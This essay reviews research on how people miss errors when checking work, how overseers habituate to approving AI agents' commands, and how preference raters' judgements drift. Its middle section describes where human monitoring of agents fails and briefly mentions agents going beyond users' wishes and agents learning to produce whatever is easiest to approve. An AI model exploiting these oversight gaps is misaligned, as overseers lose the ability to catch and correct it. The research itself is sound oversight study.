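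Nobody tested Tuddenham's idea in a laboratory for almost 30 years. In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) added a simulated nodule, a small round spot, to X-rays that already showed a real abnormality somewhere else. They compared readings of the same X-rays with and without the nodule, because separate X-rays showing one and two abnormalities would also have differed in other ways. They counted only reports of the real abnormality, which looked the same in both versions. Readers detected it less accurately when the nodule was there.

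The result changed when the team studied the question again with digital images. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015), 20 radiologists read 64 chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the images also showed another abnormality, such as a broken rib. At the midpoint between their strictest and most lenient cut-offs, the radiologists reported 34.6% of these other abnormalities without the nodule and 29.0% with it, but their false reports also fell, from 11.5% to 7.5%. Those averages correspond to a d′, which measures the ability to tell abnormal images from normal ones, of about 0.80 without the nodule and 0.89 with it. The criterion (c), which measures reluctance to report an abnormality, rose from 0.80 to 1.00. With the nodule present, the radiologists spent no less time looking and could still tell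 abnormal images from normal ones, but they were more reluctant to report anything besides the nodule.

Berbaum and colleagues then reanalysed the early experiments and found both the same reluctance and a real loss of accuracy. Reluctance is therefore the more consistent finding, while the loss of accuracy appears mainly in the older work on film. The researchers suspect that changes in radiologists' training and practice explain the difference, but they don't know.

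### Why people miss the second target

Tuddenham's explanation predicts that people stop searching early. In the first test, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, and still missed more. But total time can hide early stopping, because the extra abnormality takes time to examine. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study of CT scans, which show the body in slices. When the researchers added a nodule, readers spent nine seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the rest.

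Hollingworth and colleagues also ran their own test, asking people to find faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. Each scene had three versions, with an easy face, a hard face or both, and each person saw only one version. The 60 participants had half an hour for 60 scenes. They found 58.3% of the hard faces that appeared alone, but only 48.1% of the same faces when the scene also contained an easy one. They searched for an average of 16.5 seconds before giving up on a hard face that was alone, and 12.8 seconds if they had already found the easy one. People who stopped soonest after finding an easy face tended to show a larger drop in detection, though the correlation was modest (r = −0.32). Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version, and their detection of hard faces fell from 68.5% to 50.0% when an easy face was also present.

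Some of this early stopping was reasonable. Only a third of the 36 scenes with an easy face also had a hard one, compared with half of the 24 scenes without an easy face. Participants weren't told these figures, but they may have guessed that a second face was unlikely. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews an earlier experiment in which people who expected a second target searched for longer. A rater who finds an invented citation may likewise read on for longer if she expects the answer to have more errors.

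Stopping the search early can't explain why people miss things they have looked at. *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998) tracked the gaze of 20 radiologists and found that they looked at the real abnormality for as long with an added nodule as without one. In another study, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. They seem to have either failed to recognise these abnormalities or decided not to report them.

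Psychologists have studied these failures with simpler pictures. In 2010 Fleck, Samei and Mitroff asked people with no medical training to look for Ts among Ls, and found that they more often missed a faint T after finding a dark one. Cain and colleagues later tracked people's eyes in this kind of task. People rarely stopped searching as soon as they found the first T, and they had looked at about half of the second Ts they missed.

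One explanation for such misses is that people keep looking for more of what they have just found. Biggs, Mitroff and colleagues tested this with simulated baggage X-rays that contained nearly 100 kinds of banned item. People missed the second item less often when it had the same colour as the first or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets, and least often when the two were identical. They still missed some identical items, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. A rater who has just found an invented citation might find a second one more easily but be more likely to miss a wrong dose.

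Finding one target may also use up attention or memory needed to find the next. Cain and Mitroff found that people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared after they reported it, perhaps because they no longer had to keep track of it. Adamo and colleagues describe another experiment in which people often missed a second target if their eyes reached it within 200 to 500 milliseconds of the first. Such a short delay hardly matters to someone who reads an answer for five minutes, but keeping one error in mind while reading on might make them miss another.

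The evidence about memory is mixed. In three experiments, Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues (2019) gave people something extra to remember while they searched (*The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search*). This did not make them miss more second targets, although searching for two targets worsened their performance on some of the memory tasks. People may have prioritized the search over the memory task, so the result weakens the memory explanation without ruling it out.

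Adamo and colleagues try to combine all three explanations. They propose that the first target found stays in mind as a pattern to search for. Until it fades, this pattern takes up memory and biases the search towards similar targets. If so, people who keep searching should recover, and those who stop early should miss the most. The theory is largely untested.

### How large the effect is

Many laboratory studies have overestimated the effect because of how they calculated it, as Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) explain in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*. Suppose a reviewer finds 90% of invented citations and 65% of wrong doses, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. If 1,000 answers contain both errors, she will find both in 585 and only the citation in 315. Suppose she finds the dose first in 117 of the 585. The usual calculation excludes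 those 117 because it measures how often she finds the dose after the citation. That leaves 468 answers in which she finds both errors and 315 in which she finds only the citation, so her success rate for doses appears to fall from 65% to about 60%.

Becker and colleagues calculated the success rate to expect if the first find had no effect, and compared people's actual results with it. In two of their own experiments, with 59 people in total, the effect disappeared. In data from an experiment by Adamo and others, it shrank from 1.63 to 0.95 standard deviations, which is still large. Some radiology studies have the same weakness. In one, the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers left out the 15% of cases in which readers had missed the added abnormality.

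The effect in the forest experiment remains after the correction. After finding an easy face, participants found the hard one 46.2% of the time, compared with an expected 55.4%. The gap was twice as large for the radiologists, but there were too few of them for a precise estimate. A loss of about ten percentage points on a hard target is therefore plausible, though some tasks show no loss.

### Existing comments in code review

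Programmers usually check each other's code before it goes into use, and they can often see what earlier reviewers have written. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether a comment about one bug changes which other bugs reviewers find. They asked each of 85 developers to review one of two pieces of code, both of which contained two bugs of one type and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type.

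| Bug | Found with a comment | Found without a comment |
|---|---|---|
| First code: same type as the comment (missing value) | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| First code: other type | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Second code: same type as the comment (logic error) | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Second code: other type | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment helped greatly in the first piece of code, where it concerned a type of bug reviewers don't normally check for. The other differences could easily be due to chance. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook and do not distract them from other bugs.

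The evidence that comments are harmless is weaker than the evidence that they help. Developers who saw a comment found the other type of bug 63% of the time, compared with 71% for those who didn't, and their rate was lower in both pieces of code. The experiment had too few people to reliably detect a ten-point loss like the one in the forest task. The developers were also reading about a bug someone else had found, which may be less satisfying than finding one themselves. The researchers saw no significant evidence that people who found one bug were less likely to find a second, but careful reviewers tend to find more of everything, which could hide a small loss.

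Longer lists of comments may have a different effect. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and had 29 developers each review some of the programs, either from scratch or starting from a list of ChatGPT's comments. The AI's comments covered 42% of the planted problems on average, but the reviews that started from them covered a median of 50%, the same as reviews from scratch. If the developers had also found half of the problems the AI missed, they would have reached about 71%.

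Those problems may have been harder than average, but the developers also seem to have worked through the AI's long list of valid, often minor comments instead of searching independently. They kept 89% of the comments and concentrated on the lines the AI had pointed to. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own.

### Two errors in one AI answer

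No known experiment tests whether people find an error in an AI output less often when it appears with another error. In the code-review studies, people wrote the code or researchers planted the bugs, and AI supplied only some of the comments. Applying satisfaction of search to model answers is therefore an inference, mostly from studies in which people scanned pictures for less than a minute. Someone who reads an answer from top to bottom may be less likely to skip part of it than someone scanning a picture.

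The harm from missing a second error depends on the task. If one invented citation is enough to reject an answer, a rater can stop there without changing the decision. The harm is greater when a developer wants a full list of errors, or when someone corrects the citation and sends the answer out with the wrong dose still in it. When a rater compares two answers that both contain an invented citation, a wrong dose in one may be the only important difference between them, and a rater who is busy with the citations may not see it.

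Some obvious remedies did not help radiologists when tested. One study found no benefit from a checklist, although Berbaum and colleagues, in *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, point out that readers had to look away from the image to use it. Adamo and colleagues report that computer marks on suspicious areas also made no difference in one study. Removing the first target did help in the laboratory. A developer could try something similar by having software check the references and remove any invented ones before a person reads the answer.

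A direct test would start with sound answers and make four versions of each: one unchanged, one with an invented citation, one with a subtle error such as a wrong dose, and one with both errors. Each rater would see only one version of an answer and mark every error in it. The main comparison would be how often raters found the wrong dose with and without the invented citation. Counting every rater, regardless of which error they noticed first, would avoid the bias that Becker and colleagues identified. False alarms on the correct dose would show whether raters had become less able to spot the error or more reluctant to report it.

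Experiments on this effect need a version with a single subtle error for comparison. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted four errors in every copy of a scientific paper and gave the copies to AI reviewers. The reviewers found an error 4.9 percentage points less often beside a blatant error than beside a moderately obvious one, a difference that could be chance. Because no copy contained only one error, the study couldn't show whether the mere presence of other errors mattered.

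A test with human raters would need many reviews. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If raters found 30% of wrong doses that appeared alone, which is within that range, and 20% of those that appeared with an invented citation, researchers would need about 290 reviews of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each rater did several reviews.

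Small changes to the test could separate the explanations. Recording how far and how long raters read would show whether they stop early. Replacing the wrong dose with a second invented citation would show whether they look for more errors of the same kind, and hiding the first citation once they had marked it would test the role of memory. To test whether familiarity makes the problem worse, the researchers could first have a random half of the raters spend several weeks on answers full of invented citations.

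## Approval habits in the supervision of AI agents

People who approve an agent's commands usually find nothing wrong with them. Each check takes time, and after a few hundred uneventful ones an overseer has good reason to expect the next to be uneventful too. She may start by reading every command in full, then glance at the first few words, and eventually click "approve" as soon as the box appears. This can happen even if no particular flaw recurs, because she can learn to approve from a long run of acceptable outputs, much as people learn to dismiss security warnings after seeing many harmless notifications.

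### Why checks get shorter

Many people who work with agents could not read everything the agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read all their agents' output.

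People can read an agent's output and still miss its errors. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use a web-browsing agent that logs its steps. One participant ordered food and believed the log when it listed three items, although only two were in the basket. When participants asked how much they would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The team later built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

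In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they looked closely at important work and let low-stakes work through, especially when they were in a hurry. They also checked less when the AI had a good record. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Some had decided to stop checking, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

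Psychologists call this reduced monitoring of a reliable system automation complacency. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated it in the laboratory in 1993. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges, and they had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When watching the gauges was their only job, they caught nearly all the failures. A programmer supervising an agent resembles the volunteers who did worst, because she has other work and the agent performs steadily.

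She can also stop the requests altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have switched off its permission prompts at some point or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts off.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested how well people review these prompts before it made an automated classifier the default in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only the text had changed, so the dangerous command never ran, even if a tester approved it.

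Testers blocked only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Requiring both the classifier and the testers to approve every command would have achieved very little. Testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, which would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

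The decline during a session explains only a small part of the testers' failure, since about five in six approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from previous work with agents, or they may never have thought of them as their responsibility.

It is also unclear how much of the decline came from the prompts themselves. Anthropic says the swap came "partway through each session", but not whether it chose the position at random. Testers who approve everything without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to randomly assign testers to an early or late swap and track anyone who finished before a late swap could happen.

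Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so nobody can tell whether they lost sensitivity (d′) or became more reluctant to refuse. If they refused 3% of safe commands early in a session, which is the share of all prompts that ordinary users refuse, their d′ would have been about 0.9. If they still refused 3% later, their d′ would have fallen to about 0.2, and they could hardly have told dangerous commands from safe ones. If they later refused only 0.5%, their d′ would not have changed, and greater reluctance to refuse would explain the whole decline in refusals of dangerous commands. If they simply read fewer prompts and judged those they read as before, they would later have refused about 0.9% of safe commands.

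Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show habituation to a recurring flaw. At most, it shows a weakening response to permission prompts, nearly all of which were harmless.

The setting may also have made people less careful than usual. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt, but may also have approved thousands of harmless ones before it.

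Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was explaining why it would stop asking most users for approval. It also reports that, among real work sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. However, a model graded the harm, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because users chose their own approval mode. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, readily accepts that people tire of confirming actions. But Willison (2026) wants independent confirmation of a separate claim in the same announcement, that the new mode stopped every attempt to hijack the agent with hidden instructions.

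The classifier looked less impressive in an earlier test on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Some of these cases were found because an employee had refused the action, so people sometimes catch such mistakes in their own work. Anthropic called the classifier arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

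Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Reading a plan is useful more often, because a plan concerns what the user wants done and often has something to improve. However, the gap doesn't measure alertness to danger, since a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach.

### When danger is common

A browser game gives a rough idea of how often overseers miss threats they are expecting. Players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are malicious. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's developer analysed more than 40,000 plays, averaging about ten decisions each. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86%.

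The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the commands and the people differed, but the direction of the gap fits the experiments on rarity. The players' suspicion also led to many false alarms. For example, they blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time.

Players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, but 65% of them approved a command that ran a script with an ordinary name. They could see in the agent's log, just above the prompt, that the script would send data to an outside server. Misses fell early in a game, then rose towards the end. Complacency could explain the rise, but players may also have been rushing to fit in more commands before time ran out.

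### When a trusted system starts to fail

Complacency does the most harm when a system with a good record gets worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised experiment on this, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Six of the 48 mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 reported it in answer to a direct question.

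The physicians did reject some of the AI's suggestions. If all its answers in the last block were wrong, they disagreed with it every time they answered correctly, so they must have overruled it at least 58% of the time. Yet most did not conclude that the system had changed. They seem to have treated each disagreement as a separate case. An overseer who did the same would find it hard to notice that a new version of an agent is less reliable than the old one.

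Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to stop people from adopting a machine's answer without thinking. It did not improve their performance. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that the technique does harm.

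The experiment was demanding. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, so the cases may have become harder at the same time as the AI became worse. More than a third of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail as abruptly as the AI did in this experiment. Neely reports that the researchers call their findings initial evidence.

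Forming a view first can also fail as a safeguard because people abandon that view. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin toss decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Those who had already taken a side often switched, and the agent's preference raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were reasonable, but only 15% of the specialists mentioned it in any of their answers when they later explained their choices.

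### Errors people see and errors they miss

People trust a system less after watching it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

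Someone who expected the tool to repeat its record, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The participants' bids fell too, but by only six cents rather than the 20 that the record justified. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their own ability as well.

Anthis and colleagues showed their participants every failure. An overseer often has to find the failures herself, and any that she misses will look like successes. If one output in 20 is flawed and she notices a fifth of the flaws, it will seem to her that only one in 100 is flawed. She then has less reason to check the next output and may miss even more.

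Dissanayake and colleagues followed up their interviews with an experiment that compared visible and hidden failures. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

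In 65 of the 71 cases, the overseers did more than run the compulsory check. In 23 of those, the extra checking was general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In five others, the overseer's own test exposed the defect, but they didn't recognise it. Judged by the number of clicks or tests, the overseer would have seemed active in most of these cases.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall people did no better after a visible failure than before one, so the researchers treat this result as suggestive. There was a clearer improvement between the two halves of the experiment. The share of hidden defects participants fixed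 rose from 28% to 51% after they learned how their first three solutions had turned out, though practice could also have contributed.

A short run of good outputs may not be enough to create a habit of approving. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures for greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made no difference to how many errors they caught in the remaining seven. Workers who didn't recognise the early errors had no reason to become suspicious, which may also explain the result.

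The effort required to object had a clearer effect. Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they marked fewer as wrong. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. They seem to have applied a stricter criterion for marking a figure as wrong, and offering a bonus for accuracy did not change this. Overseers of agents may respond in the same way if they have to stop work and explain what the agent should do instead whenever they refuse a command.

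### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

An overseer who has stopped reading commands can start again, provided she can still recognize a dangerous one. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents erodes the skills supervision requires, so she may lose this ability too. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: as a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and becomes less able to step in when it fails.

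Much of the evidence cited in the position paper comes from people's own accounts or from work other than approving an agent's actions, such as writing essays with AI. The programming experiment supports part of the argument, because more skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers), so a loss of skill would matter. But people with more experience of agents were no worse at fixing defects than people with less. They were also no better, so using agents a lot had not taught them to catch the agents' mistakes. These results do not settle the question, because the researchers did not follow anyone over time.

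Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a long plan. They also warn that developers who treat approvals as a sign of success may train agents to produce whatever is easiest to approve.

### When less checking makes sense

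None of this means that people should check everything. Dissanayake and colleagues accept that exhaustive review would defeat the purpose of delegating, and that lighter checks are reasonable when little is at stake. A simple calculation shows why. A check is worth making if:

p × h × L > t

Here p is the chance that the output is flawed, h is the chance that the check will find the flaw, L is the time lost if nobody finds it, and t is the time the check takes. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful and a 30-second check would catch 80% of the harmful ones. If the harm takes an hour to repair, checking saves an average of about three seconds per command, so it isn't worth 30 seconds. If the harm takes 100 hours to repair, checking saves an average of nearly five minutes per command, almost ten times as long as the check takes.

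The same overseer can therefore be right to approve a change to a scratch file without close review and wrong to do the same for a customer database. Her experience with the agent is some evidence about p, the chance of a failure, but little evidence about L, the harm a failure would do. It may not be strong evidence about p either. Even if she would have noticed every failure, 50 harmless commands in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

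Selective checking works only if the overseer can tell which items need a closer look before she gives them one. It fails when a dangerous item looks routine, like the script with the ordinary name, when flaws leave no visible trace and her confidence grows with each one she misses, or when she no longer reads enough to notice an obvious warning sign. The commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, so a brief look should often have been enough. The testers may have judged correctly that they had nothing to lose, but someone who approves real commands with so little attention isn't matching her effort to the stakes, because she doesn't know what they are.

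Developers can make selective checking easier by asking overseers for fewer decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting agents act freely within set limits and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. Claude Code users already pay more attention to plans than to single commands, which suggests that larger, less frequent decisions may be reviewed more carefully. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and an overseer who reads only the plan will miss any dangerous command it doesn't include.

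## Rater drift in the preference data that trains language models

A preference rater's mistakes can spread through the reward model trained on her choices, whereas the damage from an overseer approving a dangerous command is usually limited to what that command does.

Rater drift is a systematic change over time in how a rater scores items of the same quality. It differs from random inconsistency. A rater who prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday may simply find the choice hard. If other raters are inconsistent in the same random way, their errors largely cancel out, but collecting more labels doesn't remove drift. Studies of people who label text and AI outputs have found a lot of inconsistency but much less drift, and some of that drift was towards stricter scoring.

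### Labels that become rarer during a task

The clearest drift in one direction was among people labelling tweets. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises a study by Beck and four colleagues, which found that the more tweets people had already judged, the less likely they were to label the next one hateful or offensive. The effect was statistically significant but small.

That study builds on an experiment reported in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), in which 917 people each labelled up to 50 tweets. The researchers randomly assigned them to different versions of the task. In two versions, people answered questions about hate speech and offensive language for each tweet before moving on to the next. In two others, they answered one question for all their tweets, then went through the same tweets again to answer the other. The table shows how often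 people applied each label.

| Order of the questions | Hateful | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet by tweet, hateful first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Tweet by tweet, offensive first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Two passes, hateful first | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Two passes, offensive first | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Raters who judged offensiveness on their first pass through the tweets called 59.0% of them offensive, compared with 54.4% for raters who judged it on their second pass. When raters answered both the offensiveness and hate-speech questions about one tweet before moving to the next, the order of the questions made almost no difference to the offensive label, so the drop seems to come from the delay or from reading the same tweets twice. Raters also used the hate-speech label slightly less often on the second pass, but the drop was about the same when they answered that question second on each tweet.

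Kern and colleagues suggest tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second pass. The change also resembles the shift to a stricter criterion that people make during a long watch. These data can't separate the two explanations because hate speech has no agreed correct labels. Both results also come from short tasks of at most 100 screens, so they are weak evidence about months of labelling.

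Pictures of cats and trucks have right answers, so raters' accuracy on them can be measured. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined the records of 2,571 crowd workers who had each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories. They found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first 100 pictures and the last 100. If every worker had been steadily 95% accurate, which was roughly the average, chance alone would have produced about one such fall. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so the later pictures weren't simply harder.

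Half of the 18 workers had passed the dataset's attention checks. The workers' accuracy curves have little in common. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 pictures, then got much worse. Another got worse soon after the hundredth picture but recovered. Mou and colleagues wanted realistic examples for testing software that decides when to hand a case to a person, so they report neither the average trend nor how many people improved. Their search shows that a few workers get much worse within a session and that attention checks miss some of them, but it doesn't show that workers as a whole drift in one direction.

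### The same question asked twice

Researchers studying preferences between AI answers have mostly measured whether people repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%).

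People were more likely to repeat a strong preference than a slight one. They chose the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, the second figure is hard to distinguish from random choice. The researchers left slight preferences out when they tested their reward model.

These figures measure inconsistency, but the paper doesn't report which way people moved in the other 24 cases. If most had moved away from the personalised answers, that would have been a sign of drift, while an even split would have suggested wavering. Even with that information, a study of ten people over three days could have detected only a large drift.

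Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched existing datasets for pairs of nearly identical items judged by the same rater. They found 683 such pairs in PRISM, the feedback dataset from the first section. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these pairs, or 20%. The figure was 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, although the paired prompts there were only similar in meaning.

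One PRISM rater scored the stock greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This is one of 44 cases in which a rater gave clearly different scores to the same exchange. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so they don't show how often this happens. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, the term survey researchers use for answers from people who have no real opinion on the question.

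The paper also calls the inconsistency "directionally biased" because, in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The 13-point difference is between raters, so it doesn't show that any of them became more lenient. For repeated items, the paper reports only the size of the gap between scores, so a rater who grew steadily stricter would look the same as one who wavered.

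### A thousand uses of one phrase

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to tracking how people react to one recurring flaw as they see more of it. It examines the phrase "rather than", which language models overuse. The phrase appeared about seven times as often in language technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. Two of the researchers each read the same 1,000 uses, without knowing which papers they came from, and marked each one as annoying, legitimate or unsure.

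The team thought that so much labelling might change the annotators, so it took 80 items that each annotator had seen early on and presented them again later under new identifiers. One annotator gave 61 of them the same label as before, and the other gave 67 the same label. Few of the changes involved the "annoying" category, and those look like wavering, since the first annotator moved three items into it and four out, while the second moved two in and none out.

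The overall rates are less tidy:

| Share of 2026 uses marked annoying | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| Second batch, on other days | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Later set, from other papers | 17.9% | 5.0% |

Most measures show no clear drift, and the changes that do appear are mainly towards strictness, the opposite of the satiation that linguists find with defective sentences. The second annotator became stricter between the first two batches but stayed level within each. The first annotator marked only four uses from 2019 as annoying in the main set, all in the second batch. The first annotator's rate held steady and then rose in the later set, while the second annotator's fell there. The later set also included papers written entirely by language models, so the surrounding items may have affected how the annotators judged each one.

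The first annotator reported finding the phrase more and more annoying and noticing variants that had not stood out before, but this person's rate barely changed across the 1,000 items. In the study of phone apps, by contrast, students stayed just as worried about risky permissions but accepted more of them. Asking raters whether their standards have changed may reveal little in either case.

Two annotators who also wrote the paper can't show how raters in general behave. They had already seen the phrase many times when reviewing other people's papers, so any early decline in their sensitivity to it could have happened before they labelled the first item. They were also looking for the flaw, and people in other studies tended to get better at noticing flaws when they did that. Both read the same number of examples, so the effect of exposure can't be separated from the effect of time. Zamaraeva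 and colleagues suggest varying how many uses people read before the ones that count toward the results, which would test the effect of exposure directly.

### Choices that raters don't recognise

Experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another, suggest that many raters would not notice if their own judgements were changing. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain why. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one".

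Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swapped answers, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Explanations of unnoticed swaps were as long as explanations of real choices and took as long to write, so a developer could not have identified them by length or writing time.

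Some people probably noticed and kept quiet. About 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had raised no objection described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. People may also be less willing to dispute a choice that a page states as fact.

The experiment took place in one sitting, and Wu, not the raters, changed the choices, so it doesn't show drift or even ordinary inconsistency. But it gives reason to doubt two safeguards. A written explanation is poor proof that a label reflects a real judgement, and a rater who misses a reversal on the next page is unlikely to notice that her standard has slipped over several months. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people who had accepted a swapped choice between two faces tended to keep to it later. If raters do the same, which Wu did not test, an accidental vote for a flawed answer could make the next such vote more likely,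 and a random error would turn into drift.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a cause that could move many raters in the same direction. Their hypothesis is that sustained stress changes what raters reward. In particular, they suspect that strained raters favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally and take a long time to steer the conversation elsewhere. They make five predictions:

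- The more distressing content a rater has seen, the more she prefers such answers.
- Models trained on these preferences show the style most in conversations about trauma or loneliness, and least in neutral ones.
- Models trained with different groups of raters differ most on emotional prompts.
- When users are in distress, affected models offer a great deal of validation for each attempt to redirect them.
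- On borderline safety prompts, affected models offer support where others give a standard refusal.

None of these has been confirmed. Only the first concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that developers hold privately. The other four concern finished models, which could be emotionally warm for other reasons, such as a company's decision to make them engaging. The paper says it would count against the hypothesis if labels stayed stable over time after adjusting for changes in topic, model version and rubric.

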